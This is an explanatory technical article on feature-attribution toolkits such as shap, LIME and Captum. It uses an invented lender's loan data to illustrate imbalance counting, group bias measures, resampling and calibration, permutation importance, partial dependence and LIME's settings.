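# Feature-attribution toolkits for machine learning: auditing imbalanced data, explaining predictions and checking the explanations

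## What feature attribution is and what the toolkits contain

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. For a given prediction, an attribution method scores each of the model's inputs by how much it contributed, usually with a positive score if the input raised the prediction and a negative score if it lowered it. Many commonly used methods date from 2014 to 2017, and anyone who can write a few lines of code can now apply them with free software packages, usually called toolkits. Developers use the methods to find faults in their models, and banks also use them to explain automated decisions to customers and regulators.

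### Classifiers, probabilities and attributions

Most of the models in question are classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes. A training procedure fits a classifier's rules to past cases whose outcomes, called labels, have been recorded. The facts that the classifier receives about each case are its features, for example a person's income, a pixel of an image or a word in a text. After training, the classifier takes the features of a new case and returns a predicted probability for each class.

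An invented lender has records of 10,000 past loan applicants. The label is default, meaning failure to repay, and 600 of the applicants defaulted. Group A has 8,000 applicants and 400 defaults, a rate of 5%. Group B has 2,000 applicants and 200 defaults, a rate of 10%. The overall default rate of 6% is realistic. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, 2025) uses four public credit datasets. The largest has 112,915 records and a default rate of 6.74%, and the smallest has 1,000 records and a rate of 30%. The paper follows the convention of treating default, the rarer outcome, as the "positive" class, so a high score counts against the applicant.

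Many classifiers do their arithmetic in log-odds and convert to a probability only at the end. The odds of default are the probability of default, *p*, divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, and the lender's overall rate of 0.06 gives about −2.75. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a model can add any number of contributions without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. However, the same step in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds takes one applicant from 6% to about 9.5% and another from 50% to about 62%. Readers may therefore want to check which scale a chart uses before reading the rest of it.

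Suppose the lender's classifier gives one applicant a default probability of 0.20, while its average output over all 10,000 applicants is 0.06. An attribution method might divide the difference of 0.14 into +0.10 for two missed payments last year, +0.06 for a high level of debt and −0.02 for a good income. Each of these scores is an attribution. The average output is the base value, and the applicants used to calculate it are the background data. Some methods instead compare the case with a single reference input, usually called a baseline, such as an all-black image. In this example the scores add up exactly to the prediction minus the base value, a property called completeness that only some methods guarantee. The scores also depend on what the case is compared with. If the analyst uses only applicants who repaid as background data, the base value will probably fall and the attributions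 will shift with it, even though the model and the applicant haven't changed.

Feature attribution happens after training and does not change the model, so the literature calls it post-hoc explanation. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, often by averaging local ones. According to the shap toolkit's page on PyPI (the Python Package Index, the main public store of Python software), its standard bar chart shows the mean absolute score of each feature across all cases. This average drops the signs of the scores. It also weights every case equally, so for the lender it would mostly describe the 9,400 people who repaid.

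### The model, the data and the world

An analyst reading such a chart may want to know what the model computes, what the data contain, or what causes people to default. Users often confuse these questions, but an attribution gives direct information only about the model.

If the chart gives an attribution score of +0.05 to an applicant's recent credit enquiries, the occasions on which other lenders looked up the person's file, then this input raised the classifier's output compared with the background applicants. The analyst can find out whether people with many enquiries default more often by counting cases in the records, without a model. If enquiries and missed payments are strongly correlated (collinearity), the classifier may rely wholly on missed payments and ignore enquiries, even though the records show a clear link between enquiries and default. Neither the attribution score nor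 the count shows what would happen if the enquiries stopped. The lender's score for the applicant might improve even though the applicant was still as short of money as before.

Similarly, group B defaults at twice the rate of group A in the data, but this does not show that the classifier uses group membership, which the lender may never have given it. Nor does it explain the difference, which could come from incomes, loan terms, how the lender chose whom to approach, or something that nobody recorded.

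Even the tools' developers sometimes describe a model's predictions as facts about the world. On shap's PyPI page, they say a chart from a model of American health-survey data reveals "how the increased risk of death peaks for men at age 60". The SHAP values behind the chart describe the model's predicted risk. They may well match the actual risk for American men, but showing that takes separate evidence. On the same page, the developers are more careful about house prices, describing what raises the *predicted* price.

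Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, a survey of 17 toolkits, that the explanation method is often as opaque as the model. A user who sees an unexpected score may therefore be unable to tell whether the model or the method produced it. For example, the lender's chart might put great weight on the day of the week on which people applied. It would look the same whether the classifier really depended on the day or the method had approximated the classifier badly.

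### Six toolkits

The toolkits below are all free Python packages, but they do rather different jobs.

The shap package computes SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Its algorithms came mainly from Su-In Lee's laboratory at the University of Washington and from Microsoft Research. The package can explain any model, but its speed depends on the type of model. It has a fast, exact algorithm for tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees and are popular for tabular data such as the lender's. It has fast approximations for neural networks and a slower, general method for all other models. It also draws charts of single predictions and whole datasets.

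LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", explains individual predictions. It alters a case many times, records the classifier's output for each version and fits a simple model to the results. According to the project's introduction, LIME needs only a function that takes the input and returns a probability for each class. The package handles text, tables and images.

Captum works only with models in PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks. According to its PyPI project page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, it includes gradient methods, which measure how the output responds to changes in the inputs, and methods that blank out or shuffle inputs. Besides feature attribution, it has functions that trace a prediction back to influential training examples or test whether a network has learned a concept that a person can name.

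InterpretML can explain opaque models, but its best-known part is the Explainable Boosting Machine, a model from Microsoft Research that needs little explaining. It is a generalized additive model, which predicts by adding up a separate curve for each feature, so an analyst can plot the curves to see how each feature affects the prediction. *Fit Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2026), the developers' description of the package on CRAN, the R language's software archive, rates its accuracy as comparable to that of random forests and gradient-boosted trees, two standard kinds of tree ensemble. A lender with 10,000 rows could test this with little effort, and if the accuracy held up, nobody would have to check whether a separate explanation was faithful to the model.

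AI Explainability 360, which began at IBM Research in 2019, has the widest range of methods of the six toolkits. Its PyPI page, *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0*, lists methods that pick out typical examples from a dataset, methods that look for the smallest change that would alter a decision, several that learn readable rules, versions of LIME and SHAP, and two measures of explanation quality. The developers sort these by whether they explain data or a model, whether they explain one prediction or the whole model, and whether the explanation is produced after training or built into the model's design. They warn that "there is no single approach to explainability that works best."

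The remaining toolkit, the Institute for Ethical AI & ML's *XAI*, shares its name with the field's abbreviation for "explainable AI". Its only attribution method is permutation importance, which measures how much a model's performance drops when a feature's values are shuffled. Most of its functions count and correct imbalances in the data before training, or compare a model's error rates between groups afterwards.

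| Toolkit | Main methods | Models | Newest release found |
|---|---|---|---|
| shap | SHAP values, exact or approximate | Any; fast exact method for tree ensembles | 0.54.1, October 2026 |
| LIME | Simple local model fitted around one case | Any classifier that returns probabilities | 0.2.0.1, June 2020 |
| Captum | Gradient methods; blanking out and shuffling inputs | PyTorch networks only | 0.9.0, April 2026 |
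| InterpretML | Explainable Boosting Machine; post-hoc explainers | Its own readable models; opaque models | 0.7.8, March 2026 |
| AI Explainability 360 | Examples, contrasts, rules, LIME, SHAP | Depends on the method | 0.3.0, July 2023 |
| XAI | Imbalance counts, permutation importance, metrics by group | Any model whose predictions the user can score | 0.3.0, November 2025 |

The last column matters because attribution software has bugs, and fixing them changes the numbers. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) report that version 0.47.1, from March 2025, corrected wrong SHAP values for tree models with missing data under newer versions of scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library. If the lender's records had gaps in the income column, an analysis run before that fix could contain errors that no chart would reveal. Version 0.45.0, a year earlier, changed the format of results for models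 with several outputs, which can break older scripts. New versions come out often. Version 0.52.0 was released on 28 May 2026, and by 16 October the project had reached 0.54.1. If an analyst records the version number with the results, the next person can check whether these changes affect them.

LIME's last listed release was on 26 June 2020, according to piwheels' *lime* (piwheels is a service that builds Python packages for small computers). The method still works, but users have waited more than six years for a release with any fix in it. Captum had a release on 17 April 2026, according to piwheels' *captum*, though its developers have retired Captum Insights, a companion tool. For InterpretML, piwheels' *interpret-core* showed steady releases up to 17 March 2026 when the list was last checked in July, so a newer version may exist.

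AI Explainability 360 needs the most caution. Its latest release was on 31 July 2023, according to Safety, a database of software vulnerabilities, and its code had last changed about three months before ecosyste.ms' *Topic* listing of May 2025. The project lists its SHAP component for Python 3.6 only, while shap itself has required Python 3.11 or later since version 0.50.0, so getting current SHAP values means installing shap directly. Maintenance can also lapse quickly. Le and colleagues gave the toolkit five out of five for active maintenance in their December 2022 review, and its last release came within eight months.

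By contrast, the XAI toolbox had a new release on 29 November 2025, according to GitPedia's *Xai*. The Institute for Ethical AI & ML still labels it alpha, which usually means software at an early stage of testing, so it seems better suited to exploring a dataset than to serving as the only check in a regulated process.

### Who uses the tools

Finance is the best-documented case, although the surveys cover AI in general more than explanation tools. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were already using AI, up from 58% in 2022, and that another 10% planned to do so within three years. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up 17% of the uses. Classifiers like the lender's belong to the other 83%, and most of these toolkits suit such models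 best. In *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, Whittaker (2026) expected the results of a newer edition of the survey by the end of 2026.

SHAP is particularly prominent in practice, according to 2023 work by the European Banking Authority that Ballegeer and colleagues cite. They also link the demand for explanations to regulation, noting that the EU's AI Act treats credit-scoring models as high-risk systems. Firms themselves seem uneasy, since lack of explainability is still among the top-ranked risks in a global survey that the law firm Burges Salmon reports in *An eye on AI in financial services*.

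Download counts are a rougher measure of use, but they cover more than finance. DepScope's *lime* page showed about 113,000 downloads a week in May 2026, and its *captum* page showed about 108,000. Its *aix360* page, for AI Explainability 360, showed 385 in April. These figures can't be read as numbers of users, because automated test systems constantly reinstall packages. But LIME's count is nearly 300 times that of AI Explainability 360, and test systems alone probably don't explain the gap. LIME's total also suggests that many projects still depend on code from 2020.

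## Counting imbalance in a dataset before training

An analyst can find imbalance in the lender's 10,000 records before training a model by counting rows. A sensible order is to count the labels, the groups and every combination of the two, then look for features that correlate with a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The analyst then splits the data so that rare combinations reach the test set, and compares error rates by group once the model is trained.

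### Labels, groups and combinations

| | Repaid | Defaulted | Total | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 7,600 | 400 | 8,000 | 5% |
| Group B | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 | 10% |
| All | 9,400 | 600 | 10,000 | 6% |

The lender's data has a class imbalance of about 16 repayers to each defaulter and a group imbalance of four group A applicants to each group B applicant. Defaulters from group B are the rarest combination, at 2% of the records. Counting groups and labels separately can miss a shortage like this. A dataset could have 5,000 people in each group and 5,000 with each label, yet contain only 100 defaulters from group B. Nearly everyone in group A would then be a defaulter and nearly everyone in group B a repayer, so a model could use group as a stand-in for label, or the reverse.

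Class imbalance makes accuracy a poor measure. A program that predicted "no default" for everyone would be right for 9,400 of the 10,000 applicants, an accuracy of 94%, but would miss every defaulter. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on a method for creating artificial examples of a rare class, describes a real case. On a mammography dataset, a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy, while always predicting the more common class gave 97.68%. More useful measures are recall (the share of actual defaulters that the model catches), specificity (the share of repayers that it correctly clears) and precision (the share of the people it flags who do default).

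The ratio between the classes is only part of what makes imbalanced data difficult. Intharah and colleagues also list overlap between the classes, noisy or borderline examples, rare cases scattered in small clusters, and too few rare cases overall. A lender with 60,000 defaulters among a million applicants has the same 6% rate but a much easier problem, so the counts are worth recording along with the percentages.

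### Correlations with protected attributes

Deleting the group column doesn't remove the information in it if other features are proxies, meaning they carry information about the group. For example, if 70% of the applicants from one postcode district belong to group B, compared with 20% overall, a model could partly recover group membership from the postcode. The analyst can look for proxies by comparing each feature's distribution between the groups, or by computing its correlation with group membership.

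Correlations compare two columns at a time, so they can miss features that identify the group only in combination. One way to find them is to train a second classifier to predict the group from all the other features. If it does much better than chance, the features together contain information about the group. This test doesn't show whether the credit model uses that information, which "Auditing a model for group bias" covers.

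### Splitting the data and comparing error rates

Analysts hold back part of the data as a test set to measure the model's errors on people who were not in the training data. A random 20% of the lender's records would contain 40 defaulters from group B on average, but a particular draw could easily contain 30 or 50. A stratified split takes 20% of each combination of group and outcome, so the test set contains exactly 40 defaulters from group B and 80 from group A.

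If the model catches 28 of the 40, its recall for group B is 70%. That figure is quite uncertain. For a rate *r* measured on *n* cases, the Wilson interval is:

( *r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *r* = 0.70 and *n* = 40, the interval runs from about 55% to 82%. Unlike the interval from the simpler textbook formula, this one can't extend below 0% or above 100%, and it is more reliable for small counts.

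If the model catches 64 of group A's 80 defaulters, its recall for that group is 80%, with an interval of about 70% to 87%. The two groups' intervals overlap, but the model may still treat the groups unequally. An approximate interval for the difference in recall runs from 7 points in group B's favour to 27 points in group A's, so the test set is too small to settle the question. With cross-validation, the lender would train five models, each time holding back a different fifth of the data for testing, and so test on all 200 of group B's defaulters. If group B's recall stayed at 70%, its interval would narrow to roughly 63% to 76%, though it would then describe the training procedure more than any one model.

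The bootstrap also works for measures without a simple formula. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the test set with replacement, recalculates the measure, repeats this many times and takes the spread of the results. *Confidence Interval Estimation*, part of the guide to Fairlearn, a Python package for measuring fairness, has an example with 18 people. The model selects 71% of one group and 45% of the other, but the middle 68% of the bootstrap results run from 50% to 89% for the first group and from 33% to 58% for the second. The developers suggest that around 100 repeats can be enough, but more would be safer for a 95% interval because its limits depend on the few most extreme results.

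### The XAI toolbox

The XAI toolbox has a function for most of these steps. The defaults given here come from the Institute for Ethical AI & ML's *Welcome to the XAI docs*, which covers version 0.0.4, an early release, so they are worth checking against the current version.

`imbalance_plot` charts the number of rows for each combination of values in the columns the user names, so one call with the group and default columns would show the lender's four cells. It cuts numeric columns into six bins unless the user lists them as categorical, which is worth doing for a label of 0 or 1. `correlations` draws a matrix or a dendrogram (a tree diagram that places related columns on neighbouring branches). It leaves out categorical columns by default, so a protected attribute stored as text would be missing from the chart.

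`balance` repeats or drops rows to bring the combinations closer in size. By default it only repeats rows, until every combination is at least half the size of the largest. In the lender's data, the three smaller combinations would each grow to 3,800 rows. The new table would have 19,000 rows, 40% of them defaults, and each defaulter from group B would appear 19 times on average.

`balanced_train_test_split` builds a test set with equal numbers from each combination, at least 20 by default. If a combination has too few rows, the function repeats some of them, unless the user sets it to stop with an error. A lender that asked for 300 rows per combination would get repeats of group B's 200 defaulters, and any confidence interval would be too narrow. Equal numbers also distort precision. A model with 70% recall and 90% specificity has a precision of about 88% when half the borrowers in the test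 set default, but 31% at the lender's real default rate of 6%.

In the documentation, the developers tell users to split the data before balancing it. However, the example code from the Institute for Ethical AI & ML on PyPI takes its training and test rows from the balanced table. Copies of the same person's row can then end up in both sets, which inflates the test score because the model is tested on rows it was trained on. From a random sample of 300 applications of SMOTE, Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% involve this kind of mistake, resampling the whole dataset before splitting it.

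`metrics_plot` compares precision, recall, specificity, accuracy, F1 and AUC between groups. F1 combines precision and recall, and AUC is the probability that the model scores a random defaulter above a random repayer. AUC is also the area under the ROC curve, which `roc_plot` draws for each group. The curve plots recall against the share of repayers that the model wrongly flags as the threshold changes. Neither function has a documented option for confidence intervals, so the lender would have to add them.

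Despite its name, `smile_imbalance` examines a model's predictions rather than the balance of the dataset. It sorts the predictions into ten bins by probability and charts how many were correct in each. The user can also set a range of probabilities for manual review, to estimate what would happen if staff decided the uncertain cases. The preset threshold of 0.5 would suit the lender poorly, since few applicants are likely to have a default risk of 50% or more.

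The toolbox is still in alpha. It had a release in November 2025, but its last substantial update seems to be much older. As of May 2025, Ecosyste.ms showed no code changes since 30 October 2021, and the functions in the current examples already appeared in the description of version 0.0.5, which the Institute for Ethical AI & ML released in April 2019. The 2025 release therefore probably brought mostly maintenance. *XAI Toolbox*, an outside assessment from before that release, called the library "very basic" compared with others, though it may be enough for counting rows.

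### Measures of data bias

Fairlearn is better maintained, with a release on 7 June 2026 according to piwheels' *fairlearn*. Its main tool, MetricFrame, applies a measure to each group and computes the differences and ratios between groups. If the lender supplies the recorded labels in place of predictions, MetricFrame returns group sizes of 8,000 and 2,000, default rates of 5% and 10%, a difference of 5 percentage points and a ratio of 0.5.

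Amazon offers a longer list of measures in SageMaker Clarify, but closed that service to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features. AWS's *Clarify availability change* describes the measures as standard formulas that users can compute themselves from counts. The table below applies the measures listed in AWS's *Pre-training Bias Metrics* to the lender, with repayment as the favourable outcome and group A as the favoured group.

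| Measure | What it compares | Lender's value |
|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | Group sizes: (8,000 − 2,000) / 10,000 | 0.60 |
| Difference in proportions of labels | Repayment rates: 0.95 − 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Average log-ratio of A's label rates to B's | 0.017 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Average divergence of each group from their midpoint | 0.005 |
| Lp-norm, with p = 2 | Straight-line distance between the label rates | 0.071 |
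| Total variation distance | Half the sum of the absolute differences | 0.05 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Largest difference for any one label | 0.05 |
| Demographic disparity | B's share of defaults minus its share of repayments | 0.14 |

Amazon's "class imbalance" compares groups, so most people would call it group imbalance. Its value of 0.60 would be the same if nobody had defaulted. Most of the other measures give the same information as each other. With only two labels, the total variation distance and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov value always equal the size of the difference in proportions, and the Lp-norm here is √2 times that. These relationships may not hold with three or more labels. AWS expects a model trained on data with a large difference in proportions to reproduce that difference in its predictions.

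The most informative addition is *conditional* demographic disparity, which averages the last measure over subgroups. Suppose 4% of short loans and 14% of long loans default in both groups. If 10% of group A and 60% of group B have long loans, the overall default rates are still 5% and 10%. The unconditional measure is still 0.14, but the conditional one is zero. Loan length would account for the whole gap in the records, but the gap could still be unfair, for example if the lender's staff steered people from group B towards long loans.

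### Resampling and what it does to probabilities

Developers often respond to class imbalance by resampling the training data. Upsampling repeats rows from the rare class, so the lender could include each defaulter about 16 times. This keeps all the information, but a flexible model may memorise the repeated people. Downsampling drops rows from the common class. The lender would keep 600 repayers to match its 600 defaulters and discard the other 8,800.

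SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, creates artificial defaulters instead. It takes a real one, **x**ᵢ, picks one of that person's five nearest neighbours among the defaulters, **x**ⱼ, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them:

**x**ₙₑw = **x**ᵢ + λ(**x**ⱼ − **x**ᵢ), with λ random between 0 and 1

If one defaulter owes £4,000 and has missed two payments, another owes £6,000 and has missed three, and λ is 0.5, the new "applicant" owes £5,000 and has missed two and a half payments. A variant called SMOTE-NC handles tables that mix numbers and categories, but it can still produce impossible combinations. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a re-evaluation of clinical prediction models, warns that such cases may damage the model's probabilities in ways that are hard to repair.

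A model is well calibrated if about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk of default do default. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) measured how resampling affects calibration on five public datasets, using random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Liu sorted the predictions into ten bins, compared the average prediction in each bin with the actual rate, and averaged the gaps to get the expected calibration error.

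| Training method | Calibration error | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| Upsampling | 0.064 | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| Downsampling | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 | 0.511 |

Downsampling more than tripled the calibration error while giving the best F1, so a developer who looked only at F1 would have chosen the method with the worst-calibrated probabilities. On the most imbalanced dataset, with 70 common cases to each rare one, the error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 rows, because another model trained on 50 balanced rows did equally badly. But because those rows were also balanced, the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of changing the class proportions. The other four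 datasets have ratios of about 3 to 1 or less, so none of the five is close to the lender's 16 to 1.

Class weights make errors on rare cases count for more in training without changing the data. They did little damage in Liu's tests, but this may not hold for other models. In logistic regression, giving a row a weight of 16 has the same effect as repeating it 16 times. Intharah and colleagues conclude that, for tabular data, neither the papers they collected nor independent studies show that new SMOTE variants beat a strong model with class weights and a well-chosen threshold. They found that new methods beat plain SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner in papers by the methods' inventors, while independent studies found smaller gains.

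### Correcting the probabilities

For downsampling, simple algebra shows how far the probabilities move. Let *p* be an applicant's true probability of default, *s* the probability after downsampling, and β the share of repayers that the lender keeps. It keeps every defaulter, so among similar applicants the odds of default go up by a factor of 1/β:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *p* / ( β(1 − *p*) )

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

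*p* = β*s* / (β*s* − *s* + 1)

The lender keeps 600 of its 9,400 repayers, so β is about 0.064. A prediction of 0.5 from the downsampled model then corresponds to a real probability of 0.06, and a prediction of 0.8 to about 0.20. On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts 2.75, the absolute value of ln β, from every applicant's prediction, so their order stays the same. A threshold of 0.5 on the uncorrected output selects the same applicants as a threshold of 0.06 on the corrected one. A shift in the model's output also changes what an attribution method explains, as "How class imbalance changes explanations" describes.

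Dal Pozzolo and colleagues derived this formula in 2015, according to *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024). It is exact only if the downsampled model's own probabilities are perfect. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) shows that it is unsuitable for random forests trained on downsampled data, because a forest's average prediction also depends on settings such as the number of features it considers at each split. Liu found that the formula does not work for SMOTE either, because the artificial cases change the defaulters' characteristics as well as their number.

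The usual alternative is to recalibrate on held-out data with the real default rate. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from the model's scores to the observed outcomes, while isotonic regression can fit any curve that never decreases. Both gave Liu lower calibration errors than the original models. However, none of Liu's seven conditions was a recalibrated model without SMOTE, so the improvement is evidence for recalibration but not for SMOTE. With only 600 defaulters, the lender also has to consider that holding some back for recalibration leaves fewer for training.

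### What counting misses

AWS's *Pre-training Data Bias* gives two ways training data can mislead: some groups may have too few examples, and the labels may be biased. Counting can reveal a shortage of examples, but not whether the labels are correct. If the lender's staff wrongly recorded 50 late payers from group B as defaulters, the group's true default rate would be 7.5%, but every table here would still show 10%. The test set would contain the same errors, so a model that learned them would score well.

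People can also be missing from the records. Only someone who received a loan can default on it, so the lender has no outcomes for anyone it turned down. If its old rules were stricter for group B, the 2,000 people on file may differ from the group's future applicants. To check, the lender would need evidence from outside the dataset, such as its log of rejected applications.

The lender also cannot count a group that it never recorded. Suppose the model catches 25 of 30 salaried defaulters in group B but only 3 of 10 who are self-employed. Group B's overall recall is still 70%, and without a column for employment nobody would see the difference. Adding columns has limits, because each further division leaves fewer people in every cell. Confidence intervals don't account for any of these problems, since they measure only random sampling variation. Fairlearn's developers expect unrepresentative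 data to cause more trouble in practice than the bootstrap's other limitations.

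## Explaining by changing inputs: permutation importance, partial dependence and LIME

Once the lender has trained a classifier, the simplest way to study it is to change its inputs and record how its outputs change. Permutation importance, partial dependence and LIME all work this way. They don't need access to the model's internals, so the lender could use them even on a model it rents from a supplier and can only query.

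### Permutation importance

To calculate permutation importance, the analyst scores the model on labelled cases, shuffles one column so that each person gets someone else's value, and scores the model again. The importance is the drop in the score. One shuffle can be unrepresentative, so the procedure in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* averages over *K* shuffles:

importance of feature *j* = *s* − (1/*K*) Σₖ *s*ₖⱼ

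Here *s* is the original score and *s*ₖⱼ is the score after the *k*th shuffle of column *j*. Suppose the lender's model has an AUC of 0.80, and three shuffles of the missed-payments column reduce it to 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72. The average is 0.71, so the importance is 0.09.

The choice of score determines what "important" means. AUC depends only on how the model ranks applicants. A lender that uses the probabilities to set interest rates may prefer log loss, which also penalises probabilities that are too high or too low. In scikit-learn's example with medical data, three scores give the same ranking of features, but the developers warn that rankings can differ considerably when classes are imbalanced. Accuracy is a particularly poor choice for imbalanced classes, as "How class imbalance changes explanations" explains.

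The labelled cases should come from the test set, because a feature the model has memorised can look important on the training data. The model also has to be reasonably good, since a feature a bad model barely uses could be very important to a better one. The spread across shuffles shows how much the result depends on the shuffling, but it doesn't include the uncertainty from a small test set or from retraining the model.

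### Partial dependence

Permutation importance doesn't show whether a higher income raises or lowers the predicted risk. Partial dependence does. To calculate it for income, the analyst sets all 10,000 applicants' incomes to £20,000, leaves their other features alone and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for £25,000, £30,000 and so on gives a curve. For a value *v* of the chosen feature, the formula is:

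PD(*v*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *f*(*v*, **x**ᵢ)

*N* is the number of people, *f* is the model and **x**ᵢ contains person *i*'s other features. The calculation doesn't use the labels.

An average can hide opposite effects in two subgroups. Suppose that raising the loan from £5,000 to £10,000 increases the predicted risk by 1 percentage point for each of the 8,000 people in group A and lowers it by 4 points for each of the 2,000 in group B. The total change is 8,000 × 1 − 2,000 × 4 = 0, so the partial dependence is the same at both loan sizes. An analyst who looked only at those two loan sizes might conclude that the model ignores loan size, although loan size affects every prediction.

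Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, demonstrated the problem with 1,000 simulated observations from this equation:

*Y* = 0.2*X*₁ − 5*X*₂ + 10*X*₂ · [*X*₃ ≥ 0] + noise

The bracket is 1 when *X*₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, so the slope for *X*₂ is +5 in about half the cases and −5 in the rest. They trained gradient-boosted trees on the data. The partial dependence curve for *X*₂ was nearly flat, even though the trees had learned both slopes.

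Their solution was the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which draws a separate line for each case. The average of these lines is the partial dependence curve. To make differences in shape easier to see, the analyst can shift the lines so that they all start at zero. When Goldstein and colleagues did this for a model of Boston house prices, the average curve was largely flat, but the predicted price tended to rise with the age of the homes in areas where homes had more rooms and to fall elsewhere.

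Ten thousand lines would be unreadable, so the lender would have to plot a sample. A random 100 applicants would include only about 20 from group B, so it would be better to sample equal numbers from each group and colour the lines by group.

### LIME

The simple model that LIME fits around a case is the solution to an objective that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) set out in *Why Should I Trust You?*:

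explanation(*x*) = the *g* that minimises Σ π(*z*) ( *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′) )² + Ω(*g*)

Here *x* is the case, *f* is the classifier and *g* is the simple model, usually a linear one. Each *z* is an altered version of the case, and *z*′ describes it with ones and zeros. For a text, LIME deletes words at random, and *z*′ records which words remain. For an image, it greys out patches. It then gets the classifier's probability for each altered version and gives more weight to versions close to the original:

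π(*z*) = exp( −*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ² )

*D* is a distance and σ is the kernel width, which controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term Ω(*g*) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to limit the explanation to *K* features. They chose these with lasso, a regression method that drops weak features, and then fitted the coefficients by weighted least squares.

A positive coefficient means that the word or patch raised the probability of the class among the altered versions. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one message, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

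The explanation can only contain effects that *z*′ can describe. For example, if a classifier labels photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tint, no set of patches will reveal that reason.

For tabular data, the LIME package by default divides each numeric feature into quartiles, so the lender's chart would have labels such as "debt above £8,000". *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives a formula for the coefficients. When the kernel width is large, each coefficient reduces to the model's average output for artificial cases in the same bin as the applicant, minus its average for those in the other bins. If the averages are 0.10 for high debt and 0.05 for all lower levels, the coefficient is +0.05.

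As a result, applicants who fall in the same bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different probabilities. The coefficients therefore can't always add up to the prediction, so LIME lacks completeness.

### LIME's settings

**Kernel width.** A small example shows why the width matters. The function *f*(*x*) = *x*³ has a slope of 0 at *x* = 0. Fitting a straight line by least squares to its values at −*h*, 0 and *h* gives:

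slope = Σ *x* *f*(*x*) / Σ *x*² = 2*h*⁴ / 2*h*² = *h*²

The fitted slope is 1 for *h* = 1 and 0.01 for *h* = 0.1. The slope of 1 correctly summarises the rise between −1 and 1, but gives little information about what happens at 0. A wide kernel has a similar effect to a large *h*, because it lets distant points influence the line.

LIME's documentation gives the default width σ for tables as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. With binned features, an artificial applicant has weight exp(−*k*/2σ²), where *k* is the number of features on which they fall in a different bin from the real applicant. The default explanation is therefore not very local, because an artificial applicant who differs on every feature still has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for one who matches on all of them.

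Very narrow kernels can instead make every coefficient zero, as *s-LIME* (2022) reports for a width of 0.1 on a wine dataset. At that width, a sample that differs from the explained case in even one bin gets almost no weight. The samples that still count match the case in every bin, so they contain no differences from which to estimate a coefficient.

Garreau and von Luxburg found that, between these extremes, a coefficient's sign can change with the width. They recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory. However, *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) reports a simulation in which smaller widths recovered the known local pattern more clearly, and notes that there is no widely accepted rule for choosing the width on real data. A practical compromise is to run LIME at half, one and two times the default width, and report only features whose coefficients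 keep the same sign.

**Discretisation.** The number of bins can matter as much as the width. Suppose a linear model has a feature spread evenly between −10 and 10. With four bins, a value of 1 falls in the bin from 0 to 5. The mean of that bin is 2.5 and the mean of the others is about −0.83, so LIME's coefficient is 3.33 times the model's true slope. For a value of −1, it is −3.33 times the slope. With five bins, both values fall in the middle bin. The mean of that bin and the mean of the others are both 0, so the coefficient is zero however steep the slope is. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiment with ten such features, going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

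If the user turns binning off, each coefficient becomes a slope per standard deviation of the training data, as Patel (2026) notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. The package also draws its artificial cases around the average of the data unless the user sets `sample_around_instance`. Few of the default samples would be close to an applicant with unusually high debt. Even with that setting, the spread of the samples comes from the whole dataset, which *bLIMEy* (2019) identifies as a further loss of locality.

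**Number of samples.** LIME uses 5,000 samples by default for tables and 1,000 for images. More samples reduce the random differences between runs (covered in "Checking an explanation for stability and faithfulness"), but they don't correct a badly chosen kernel width. A narrow kernel needs more samples because it gives most of them almost no weight.

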